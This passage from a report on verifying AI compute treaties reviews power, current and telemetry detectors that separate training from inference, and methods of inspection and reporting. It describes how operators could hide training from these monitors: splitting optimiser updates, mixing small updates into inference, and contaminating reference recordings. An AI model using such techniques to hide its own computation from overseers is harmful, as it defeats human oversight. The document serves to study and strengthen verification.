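On a single chip, the optimiser update is the clearest sign of training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory speed to limit this step. The arithmetic units are then mostly idle, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less current.

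The chips in a large cluster also train in step. They calculate separately, exchange results and start again, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. At the end of a training step, it may drop by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a device for smoothing these swings. Chips serving a chatbot have no common rhythm because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

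How hard a chip is working is a much weaker sign of training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) examined 286 ways of running models without training them. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt, for example, can keep a chip as busy as training does. Detectors therefore have to use changes in the measurements over time.

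Researchers have tried to tell training from inference with measurements taken at several distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that chips report about themselves, while Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson used the same kind of probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, but looked for any departure from declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates a meter on the power supply to a whole building.

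| | Sensor | Readings per second | Hardware | What inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1 | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | The chip and the software that reports the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe around the power cables | 10 million | One H200 | The probe |
| Kimpson | Probe around the power cables | 200,000 | One H200 | The probe and the recordings of declared work |
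| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Meter on the building's supply | 20, though 2 can be enough | Simulated | The meter |

### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari took nine standard readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. They made 1,404 runs on chips ranging from a laptop model to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised as something else.

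The researchers fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings from runs not used in the fitting, it labelled 98.2% correctly. It missed about 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of other work as training. When they left one chip model out of the fitting and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work was above 99%.

The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and refitting the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been fitted on examples of a family, it caught every further case. An inspector cannot count on having examples, so the researchers also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of the fitting data. Detection then averaged 92.2%, and was below 90% for five families.

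The last round gave the evader the inner workings of an earlier classifier, and its disguises succeeded up to 94% of the time. After the researchers refitted the classifier on related disguises, it caught 87% of one unseen family of disguises and 43% of another, in which the operator mixed small parameter updates into a large amount of inference. A state trying to break a treaty might well obtain the inspectors' software, so the 87% and 43% are more relevant to that case than the 98.2%.

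The classifier did better when the disguised training ran on several chips together. It detected at least 99.6% of each such family, even when its training data included no examples of that family. This is encouraging because a run large enough to exceed a compute cap needs many chips, but the experiments used at most eight chips in one server.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator that controls the software can return false values or replay readings from permitted work, and no improvement to the classifier would detect this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want chips with a protected way to take the readings, signed messages to carry them, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Current chips do not provide this protection.

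One of their side experiments shows why a second sensor would help. For 49 workloads, they compared the power draw reported by a desktop computer's chip with readings from a smart plug at the wall. The two agreed fairly well for ordinary work. Some disguises, however, made the rest of the computer draw 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 for ordinary work, and only the plug recorded the difference.

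### A current probe outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends devices that monitor chips from outside, so that inspectors don't have to rely on security features built into the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one such device, a Rogowski coil, which senses changes in a cable's current from the magnetic field around it. They made 930 five-second recordings of an H200 doing ordinary work, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

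Their random forest first decided whether a recording showed AI work, then whether that work was training. It was 97% accurate on AI models left out of the fitting. With 1/256 of the readings, it was still about 95% accurate, so inspectors might be able to use slower equipment.

The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The table gives the share the detector caught when they fitted it only to ordinary work and when they also fitted it to the other three disguises. The ranges reflect differences between models.

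| Type of disguise | Fitted to ordinary work | Fitted to the other disguises as well |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing small updates with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The last disguise worked well because the update took up only about 1% of each recording, too little to change the averages the detector used. The added rule searches each recording for one brief, deep dip in current with the slow variations typical of an optimiser update, and changes the label from inference to training if it finds one.

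Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it raised no false alarms in their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added false alarms. They also designed the rule after seeing the disguise it catches, so the 98–100% figure is weak evidence of how it would perform against an operator who knew about it.

The disguises cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning in the four models for which the researchers report slowdowns. At the upper end, a hidden run would take more than three times as long, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

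The recordings were also easier to classify in some ways than data from real monitoring would be. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, which a short sample from a larger training run might not. The inference recordings covered only the processing of input text, although a chatbot also spends much of its time generating answers.

Kimpson found that small differences of this kind matter. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two detectors, one fitted only to ordinary work and the other fitted to disguised work as well. Kimpson tried both on new recordings from an H200. The detector fitted to disguised work caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it missed the hardest of the three runs entirely. An inspector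 could not have predicted either result from the original data.

Operators may also worry about what else a probe would reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of models and to reconstruct users' text. A treaty would therefore need rules on who may see and keep the recordings.

### Checking for departures from declared work

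Inspectors could record what an operator's declared work looks like and flag anything different, rather than learn what training looks like. Kimpson calls this a signature check, and Scher and Thiergart had proposed it earlier. Inspectors would not have to anticipate every way to disguise training, and an operator would have to make hidden training look like its own declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike ordinary training.

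Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and declared three kinds of work: generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle. A program fitted only to recordings of this work scored how unusual each five-second stretch was. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of a separate set of recordings of declared work exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five successive stretches exceeded the threshold, so that a single odd reading would not trigger it.

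On the test day, the recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was three seconds. In separate tests on five kinds of disguise, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training.

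The margin was thin in the hardest case, when training and inference ran on the chip at the same time. The lowest score for that training was 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. With a different sample of the same calibration recordings, the threshold could plausibly have been as high as 0.641. Kimpson's disguises also did not adapt to the monitor or include the mixture of small updates and inference that had defeated earlier detectors most often.

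An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and its scores could not distinguish that work from training. If Tarnfield used a few chatbot chips to render video, inspectors would get the same alarm as for a forbidden training run. They would have to treat the alarm as a reason to ask questions, as nuclear inspectors treat anomalies, not as proof of a violation.

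### Faulty reference recordings

The signature check depends on two sets of reference recordings, one to define normal work and one to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson altered each set to test the effect.

| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Would inspectors notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle and prompt reading missing from both sets | Detected, but often during an alarm that was already on | In alarm 99.97% of the time while idle | Yes |
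| Idle and prompt reading missing from the first set, idle included in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | No, unless they test with known training |
| A little training in the threshold set | Hardest hidden run missed | Fewer flags than before | No, and a test with ordinary training still looks normal |
| Training in the set that defines normal work | Similar training missed | Fewer flags as the share of training grows | No, unless they test with similar training |

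In the second case, idle chips scored as highly unusual because the first set contained no examples of them. The threshold rose to accommodate those scores, so hidden training scored below it. Inspectors could cause this failure without anyone cheating, by forgetting to record one kind of declared work.

An operator could cause the last two faults deliberately by training while inspectors make the recordings. Adding just 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches in the threshold set reduced detection of the hardest hidden run to zero. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test.

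Inspectors would therefore need to make sure that no training happens while they record, which is difficult before they have a working monitor. They could record under close supervision, perhaps with the operator's own files and outside connections removed. Afterwards, they would need to run known training on the chips from time to time, including examples as close as possible to declared work, and check that the monitor detects it.

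They would also have to record the reference on several days. A reference made from four minutes of answer generation flagged 11% of the rest of its own run, but 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson's full reference, recorded over several sessions, flagged only 5 of 850 stretches of answer generation over five days.

This would be a considerable burden for a commercial operator. Kimpson's declared work came from a single model with 168 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the model Tarnfield plans to train. If Tarnfield offered ten models and updated them every month, inspectors might need new recordings each time. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow with the number of models.

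### False alarms across a cluster

A false-alarm rate that is manageable for one chip can produce too many alarms to handle across thousands. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips separately would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour (100,000 ÷ 8.8). Tarnfield's 2,000 chips would produce about 230 an hour.

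Even that calculation uses very little evidence about working chips, because the H200 was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for only 0.475 hours (about 29 minutes). The table lists idle time and answer generation separately, and includes a classifier that Kimpson fitted to examples of training on the same chip. The upper limits are approximate 95% bounds.

| Monitor and declared work | Hours watched | False alarms | Hourly rate for 100,000 chips | Upper limit |
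|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, idle | 8.35 | 1 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Signature check, generating answers | 0.475 | 0 | 0 | 630,000 |
| Classifier, idle | 8.35 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Classifier, generating answers | 0.475 | 3 | 630,000 | 1.6 million |

The signature check may raise almost no false alarms on chips serving a busy chatbot, or it may raise several an hour on each chip. A few weeks of recordings would narrow this range considerably and should be made before anyone decides to rely on the method.

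Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would have a similar problem. With a false-positive rate of 3.1%, it would wrongly flag about 37 of Tarnfield's 1,200 chatbot chips at any moment. Across 100,000 chips doing permitted work, it would flag about 3,100.

Inspectors could greatly reduce these numbers by combining chips. A large training run occupies many chips at once, so an alarm on only one is much less worrying. Suppose inspectors responded only when at least three of the eight chips in a server raised alarms within the same minute. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the chance of this in any given minute is

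**56 × (1 ÷ 528)³ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁷**

where 56 is the number of ways to choose three chips from eight and 528 is the number of minutes in 8.8 hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers, so inspectors would receive about seven false alarms a day instead of 11,000 an hour.

The calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are unrelated. But a software update or a change in customer demand could cause false alarms across a whole server or building at once. Researchers would need recordings from many chips in normal service to find out how often this happens, and Kimpson did not test several chips together.

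### One meter for a whole building

A meter on a building's power supply would need much less equipment than a probe on every chip, but it would record only the combined load. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulated data to test whether the rhythm of training would still be visible in that load. The training part of the data follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of the electricity grid. In that model, a cluster completes a training step about once a second, and its power draw falls by around 30% while the chips exchange results.

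The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. A search for one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The researchers therefore adapted a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measure how strong each frequency is in each frame. They then search for the path through the frames with the highest score:

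**score = (total strength along the path − total size of its jumps in frequency) ÷ number of frames**

Strength is the logarithm of the power at that frequency, relative to the median for the frame. Jumps are in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. A training run's rhythm stays strong while its frequency changes slowly, so it scores well. Random noise also has strong points, but a path that connects them has to make large jumps.

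The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with the threshold set for false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so inspectors could not rely on an ordinary slow meter.

The researchers then tested eight kinds of disguise. Only one, a highly irregular workload, hid training in a large share of the five-minute periods, up to 73% in its strongest form. Real training runs last much longer than five minutes, so evidence accumulates. After a day, the method had caught 87% of the runs that used this strongest form. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped detection even with longer monitoring.

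This disguise made the training less effective, though it did not slow the chips. In a trial with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after careful tuning. If the same ratio held for large models, an operator would have to hide about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match an ordinary run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers have not yet tested whether the penalty is similar at that scale.

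The day-long test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, but it assumed that the hidden run used a large share of the building's AI computing power. Training took up 90% of that power in the main simulations and at least 20% in the others. Tarnfield's new run would use 500 of its 2,000 chips, or 25%. But in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the 386 chips needed to reach the cap in thirty days would make up only 0.4%. The simulated permitted work included four small training runs of about 1.25% each, so there is no reason to expect the test to flag an even smaller one.

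Very large clusters would therefore need meters closer to the chips. With one meter for every 100 chips, a 100,000-chip cluster would have 1,000 meters. If each had the false-alarm rate found in the simulation, inspectors would receive one or two false alarms a day in total, which a small team could investigate.

#### Evidence from real facilities

Grid measurements suggest that training can be visible from a distance. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of recordings by the US utility Dominion, in which an AI load varied regularly about 0.4 times a second. People first mistook this for a grid stability fault. The recordings show that the signal can reach a distant meter, but not how often a detector would find it or confuse it with something else.

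Operators also have an ordinary reason to remove the rhythm, because large power swings are bad for the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software eliminated the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. The simulated detector had worked well with partial smoothing, but nobody has tested it on a real load like this one. Batteries or other energy storage could have a similar effect. Inspectors could put a meter between the storage and the chips, or the treaty could restrict smoothing, although grid operators might object to that.

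Servers doing permitted work may also repeat the same steps in a regular cycle, for example when they only read prompts or process large batches of text overnight. Even a single A100 shows a faint cycle from its own power management. The simulated inference did not include these cases, and the researchers had no measurements from real chatbot clusters to check it against.

### Timing tests on untrusted chips

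Another approach is to give a chip a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. They tested four kinds of task on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older T4. Three were calculations that took longer when a language model was also using the same parts of the chip.

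The fourth task tests what is in the chip's memory. Inspectors fill most of the memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable time, ask for a calculation that uses all of the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of test data, fetching it added more than 350 milliseconds, an easily recognisable delay. A language model too large to fit beside the test data also caused a visible delay.

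These tests show whether a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside inference, not training, and report no error rates. The tests would be most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle. An operator could not use the occupied memory for a hidden model without risking a late answer.

These methods are less practical for chips that serve customers. The continuous calculations used extra power and slowed the language models. The memory test hardly affected speed, but it takes up memory by design. A 20-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers needs 40 gigabytes, so it would not fit beside 60 gigabytes of test data on an 80-gigabyte H100. Inspectors would have to use less test data, which would leave more room for hidden work.

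### From an alarm to a compute total

None of these methods measures how much compute a training run has used. Suppose a monitor showed that 500 of Tarnfield's H100s had been training for thirty days. At full 16-bit speed, they could have performed 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the monitor could not distinguish the approved run of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP from one that had broken the cap. A power meter would narrow the range only slightly. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use puts only a loose limit on total compute.

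Permitted training causes a related problem. Tarnfield's 300 fine-tuning chips would set off a training detector all day. Adding fine-tuning to a signature check's reference could make the check miss forbidden training. When fine-tuning runs made up just 7% of the recordings that defined normal work, Kimpson's monitor missed another fine-tuning run completely.

The detectors therefore suit areas where no training is allowed. If Tarnfield kept its 1,200 chatbot chips in a separate area, confirmed training of any size there would be a violation, so inspectors would not need a FLOP total. In the area where training was allowed, they would have to rely on transcripts and re-running.

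Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. Its rollouts, which are inference, can take most of the compute, and the optimiser updates could run on other chips. A perfect detector of optimiser updates would then find the training, but most of the chips involved could still look as if they were serving an ordinary chatbot. None of the three studies that used real chips to detect training lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads.

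## Continuous monitoring or periodic declarations

A treaty that relied on such sensors would still have to specify how often operators report and how soon anyone checks the reports. Tarnfield might file a statement every three months, or instruments might monitor its chips continuously. Researchers have published three broad assessments relevant to this choice, and all combine operators' records with some form of independent checking.

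### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, starts from two questions that nuclear inspectors ask about a country's declarations, whether they are correct and whether they are complete. To judge correctness, inspectors need to know whether the operator did the declared work and whether that work was allowed. To judge completeness, they need to know whether known clusters did any undeclared work and whether any clusters are hidden. An operator that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks, so the system is only about as strong as that check.

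The RAND researchers then collected more than twenty verification methods from AI research, arms control and other fields. They looked for ways around each method, improved the design and tried again, and they tested their findings in interviews with 18 experts. Finally, they grouped the more promising methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle do all four checks alone, so one layer might still catch a violation that another missed.

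| Layer | What it would check | Readiness and remaining research |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, data and code that each chip used | Some features exist but are probably hackable, and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware beside the chips, and better methods of analysis |
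| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time and energy | Needs better models of normal work, tamper-proof server cases and trusted clusters for re-running |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether employees know of false declarations or hidden work | Could start soon, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether employees' accounts agree with the declarations | Could start soon, but some people may lie convincingly |
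| National intelligence | Any of the four questions, without the operator's help | Already in use elsewhere, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

The first layer would show inspectors the most, but it may take the longest to make secure. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in related protections on its own and AMD's processors. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips, though precise monitoring might require one device per chip.

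Whistleblowing needs much less technology. Under one design, a company would regularly send relevant employees to an office that inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also point out false statements in declarations about their own work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. There could be fewer if AI systems do more of the engineering.

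These findings apply to violations far above the draft treaty's cap, because the RAND researchers considered work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% utilisation would perform 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the cap. The researchers warn that sensors may miss small violations within their margin of error, and that a small project needs few accomplices. They think chip security features and network taps might work at a smaller scale, but those are among the layers that need the most engineering.

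### Where the other assessments agree and differ

Scher and Thiergart rated individual methods in November 2024 and estimated how long each would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of what each chip is used for | High | Under 1 year |
| Power and network readings, compared with a baseline that inspectors record while they can see the code | High | Under 2 years |
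| Accounting for chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

A registry scores well because it requires little more than record-keeping, but checking the records is harder. The short estimate for chip-hour accounting probably covers only the method, not a complete system, since the accounting relies partly on re-running.

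In the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assessed which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judged that rules on computing in data centres were not verifiable in 2025 but would be after those five years. This conclusion is fairly optimistic, given that they assumed developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, training methods would improve quickly, and the treaty would cover even secret government work.

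All three assessments conclude that technical checks need years of work and that states would have to build a computing facility both sides trust. They disagree more about which method to rely on first. Harack and colleagues think a quick start may be possible using the protected-computing features that some AI chips already have, while the RAND researchers doubt that these features would withstand an attack by a state. Harack and colleagues also think engineers might design and install external devices within several months, whereas the RAND researchers stress how much effort it would take to produce perhaps millions of them. The RAND researchers treat whistleblowers and interviews as full layers of verification, while Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement on its own.

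The three assessments share some authors, so their points of agreement are not independent results. Scher helped write both the Oxford study and the earlier assessment with Thiergart, and Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford study and the RAND paper. All three also predate the 2026 experiments with power and current sensors. Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data could not yet reliably identify what a chip was doing. The later experiments suggest this was too pessimistic for single chips, although false alarms remain a problem.

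### How soon a violation would come to light

Harack and colleagues distinguish four steps: an operator does the work, the operator commits to a record of it, inspectors check that record, and somebody acts on the result. Months can pass between these steps. Inspectors generally want short gaps, while operators may prefer long ones because leaks about an old model do less damage.

The next table compares four ways to report on a cluster. Its entries are judgements based on the three assessments and the sensor experiments.

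| | Delay before detection | Completeness | Tampering | Exposure of secrets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filings | Up to three months, plus checking time | Whole period, if honest | Operator writes the filing, but a hash can prevent later changes | Low if they contain only totals and hashes | Low |
| Event-based reports | None if filed in advance, unlimited if withheld | Only the events reported | Operator can simply stay silent | Low to high, depending on whether they include code | Low unless events are frequent |
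| Random inspection | Days to months | A sample of chips and dates | Hard to prepare for if old evidence survives | Moderate to high, because people enter the site | Moderate |
| Constant telemetry | Seconds to minutes | All monitored chips, but not the purpose of their work | Depends on who controls the sensors | High for detailed readings, lower for averages | High |

Quarterly filings have one advantage over event-based reports. If Tarnfield sends no event report, either nothing happened or the company has hidden something. A quarterly filing that lists no training is a definite statement that inspectors can later disprove if it is false.

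According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, detecting violations several times faster raises the cost of most methods by about the same factor. Checking declarations every three days instead of every ninety would therefore cost roughly thirty times as much. Eventually the extra speed stops being useful, because officials may need days to ask for an explanation and decide what to do.

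Random visits may also come at the wrong time. If visits happen at random, on average once every *T* days, the chance that one falls during a run lasting *L* days is

**1 − e^(−*L*/*T*)**

Inspectors who visit at random, once a month on average, would have a 63% chance of arriving during a thirty-day run and a 0.4% chance of arriving during a three-hour run. Random inspection therefore works much better if the chips keep evidence for inspectors to find later, such as the memory snapshots that Shavit proposed.

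#### What a late filing can do

The largest clusters could reach the cap within hours, but a quarterly filing might arrive weeks after the run had ended, too late for anyone to interrupt it. By then the operator could have copied the model to other sites.

The filing could still deter an operator that expected inspectors to expose a lie and states to punish it. But a government that believed the model would give it a decisive military advantage might accept the punishment. The filing would more plausibly deter a company that wants to stay in business.

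Filings also help establish who was responsible for a violation. Suppose Tarnfield rented chips to a customer who secretly trained a model on them. The RAND researchers suggest that a cloud company or its government should usually notice it before foreign inspectors do. If Tarnfield reported the violation promptly, suspicion would fall mainly on the customer. If Tarnfield had instead filed a clean record and committed to it with a hash, it could not later claim to have reported the run.

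Continuous monitoring gives an earlier warning than periodic declarations, but it doesn't by itself stop the chips from running. The 2025 draft gives a state 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the draft's optimistic speed, more than eight times the cap. Clusters of this size would need an automatic cut-off or connections too slow for large-scale training. Tarnfield's cluster would need days to reach the cap, so people would have time to respond to an alarm.

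### Why readings need a declaration

The same power readings can fit different accounts of the work done. The RAND paper gives an example with two servers. In a given period, the first can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator gives each server the job it does best and produces 200 units of each job, but declares that the servers did the opposite jobs and produced 100 units of each. The power readings fit this false account, so the operator keeps half the work secret. Inspectors can detect this only by asking why anyone would divide the work so badly, which requires knowing what the operator says each server did.

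A declaration also lets inspectors calculate how much of the chips' time an operator has explained:

**chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × highest plausible utilisation)**

Inspectors assume the highest plausible utilisation so that a cheat cannot hide computation by claiming its chips ran slowly. Tarnfield declares 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP for its new model, which accounts for about 292,000 H100-hours if inspectors assume 50% utilisation. The power meters show 360,000 hours of activity because the company's chips achieved only 40%. Tarnfield is honest, but it has 68,000 unexplained chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

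The RAND researchers suggest helping such operators run their chips more efficiently, and perhaps compensating them. A signature check also needs a declaration of the work to compare against. Without one, inspectors would know only that Tarnfield's training area was busy, which the treaty allows.

### A mixed system for one cluster

A workable system for Tarnfield would combine the methods. The following arrangement is hypothetical, but most of its parts come from the three assessments.

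Tarnfield first files a standing declaration, which stays valid until the company changes it. The declaration assigns 1,200 chips to the chatbot and names the model they serve. It assigns the other 800 to a separate training area and includes the approval for the new run. Tarnfield must amend the declaration before it moves chips between the areas or starts a different kind of work. It also sends the international body a hash of its job records every day.

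Each of the cluster's 250 eight-chip servers has a power meter in a tamper-evident case. The detailed readings stay in the building. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, reading instrument logs on site under the facility owner's supervision. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the IAEA's methods for use in AI agreements.

An alarm does have to leave the building, but it could travel over a narrow one-way link that carries one bit per server per minute, meaning "normal" or "unusual". Tarnfield's servers would together send 45 kilobytes a day, so stealing its 40-gigabyte model through the link would take about 2,400 years. A valuable algorithm could still leak, since a few kilobytes might be enough to describe one. Tarnfield's engineers would therefore need to inspect the meters and check that the link carried nothing else.

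Suppose 40 of Tarnfield's chatbot servers send the signal "unusual" for an hour one night. The international body first asks for an explanation, and Tarnfield answers that it was processing a large batch of documents for a client. Inspectors select several of the affected chip-hours and have the company load the records into a trusted cluster. If the re-run results and timings match, Tarnfield adds batch processing to its declaration and inspectors record a new baseline.

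If the results do not match, the inspectors examine those servers more closely and interview the people who run them. They can then ask for more intrusive checks, such as direct access to the code, or, in a serious case, a temporary shutdown. An inspector who arrives within 24 hours would count the chips, examine the seals on the meters and compare the stored readings with the hashes. By then, the 320 chips in those servers could have performed at most about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP at the draft's optimistic speed. That would be a violation because it exceeds the monitored threshold, but it is less than 3% of the cap.

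Inspectors would also check some work that had raised no alarm. If the chips had saved snapshots of their memory, checking about 16 randomly chosen chip-hours a month would give inspectors a 95% chance over a year of sampling part of a run at the cap. The resource-intensive steps, re-running work and visiting the site, would apply to only a small part of the cluster's work.

The RAND researchers estimate that keeping records of the text a large model processes adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. They suggest deleting private conversations after a few days unless inspectors have found a discrepancy.

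### Objections about espionage and remote control

Operators and states have good reason to worry about sensors inside their data centres. Harack and colleagues accept that inspectors need fairly continuous information to be confident of compliance, and that each flow of information gives attackers another way in. They report that a power sensor taking 1,000 readings a second can leak data from a chip even when its own protections are on. They propose releasing only averages, which they consider too coarse to leak data in this way, and analysing the detailed readings inside a trusted facility.

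If a state insisted on sharing only averages, the choice of detectors would be limited. Kimpson's monitor took 200,000 readings a second. Those readings could not leave the site, so the analysis would have to run in the building on equipment both sides trusted. Rahman and Tajdari's detector needs only one reading a second, but it relies on the chips' own reports being accurate.

A monitoring device could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The RAND researchers propose that all parties use the same simple, published design. Operators could take apart a random sample of the devices and watch manufacturers assemble the rest. Even harmless-looking readings could reveal where a military site is, because the exact time at which a sensor registers a distant shock depends on its location. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise clocks, and advise states to keep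 AI data centres away from other secret facilities. They concede that checks on military computing might still have to be less detailed.

Some monitoring schemes would make operators depend on outside permission. In one design, chips slow down or stop unless they receive a new digital licence at regular intervals. A rival government could then damage a country's economy by withholding licences. The RAND researchers suggest requiring several parties to approve any decision to withhold licences, or letting the operator's own side issue them while inspectors watch. Under the second option, inspectors could see which chips were active but could not switch them off.

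A broken connection raises a similar problem, because the operator may have cut the link to hide a violation or lost it through an ordinary fault. For sealed data centres that move between secret locations, Harack and colleagues propose an automatic re-inspection after a set period without contact. A fixed cluster like Tarnfield's could instead keep recording during the outage, and inspectors could read the missing data on site.

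States that want to check on others worry instead that remote monitoring will tell them too little. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could defeat some remote checks by refusing to update a chip's firmware. They would reduce on-site inspections only as tamper-resistant chips become available. Scher and Thiergart likewise think giving inspectors more access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code on a chip has less need for a sophisticated sensor, though this exposes more of the operator's secrets.

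## Compute-reporting rules tried in the United States and the European Union

No operator has yet filed reports under a treaty, but American and European governments already impose legal duties on developers based on how much compute they use. These rules have much higher thresholds than the draft treaties, set no cap and involve no foreign inspectors. Because there is no cap, a developer that understated its compute would avoid paperwork and scrutiny but would not gain a forbidden model. The rules are therefore a better test of definitions, forms and deadlines than of whether reporting can catch a developer determined to cheat.

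### The American order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on large models and large clusters. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security) had to report their current and planned training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

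Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the first duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The second covered clusters in a single data centre with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, more than 6,000 times the registration limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Tarnfield's 2,000-chip cluster would have been far too small to report, and its planned run would have needed a report only if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

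The order did not specify a number format for the cluster threshold. A cluster of 60,000 H100s can perform about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers, which is above it, so its owner could have decided in good faith not to report it.

The order also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign customer who used their chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had proposed such a rule by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). This approach is useful for a treaty because the report comes from someone other than the developer. If the owner of a cluster and its customer both had to report the same run, an inspector could compare the two filings, and both companies would have to cooperate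 to hide a false one.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

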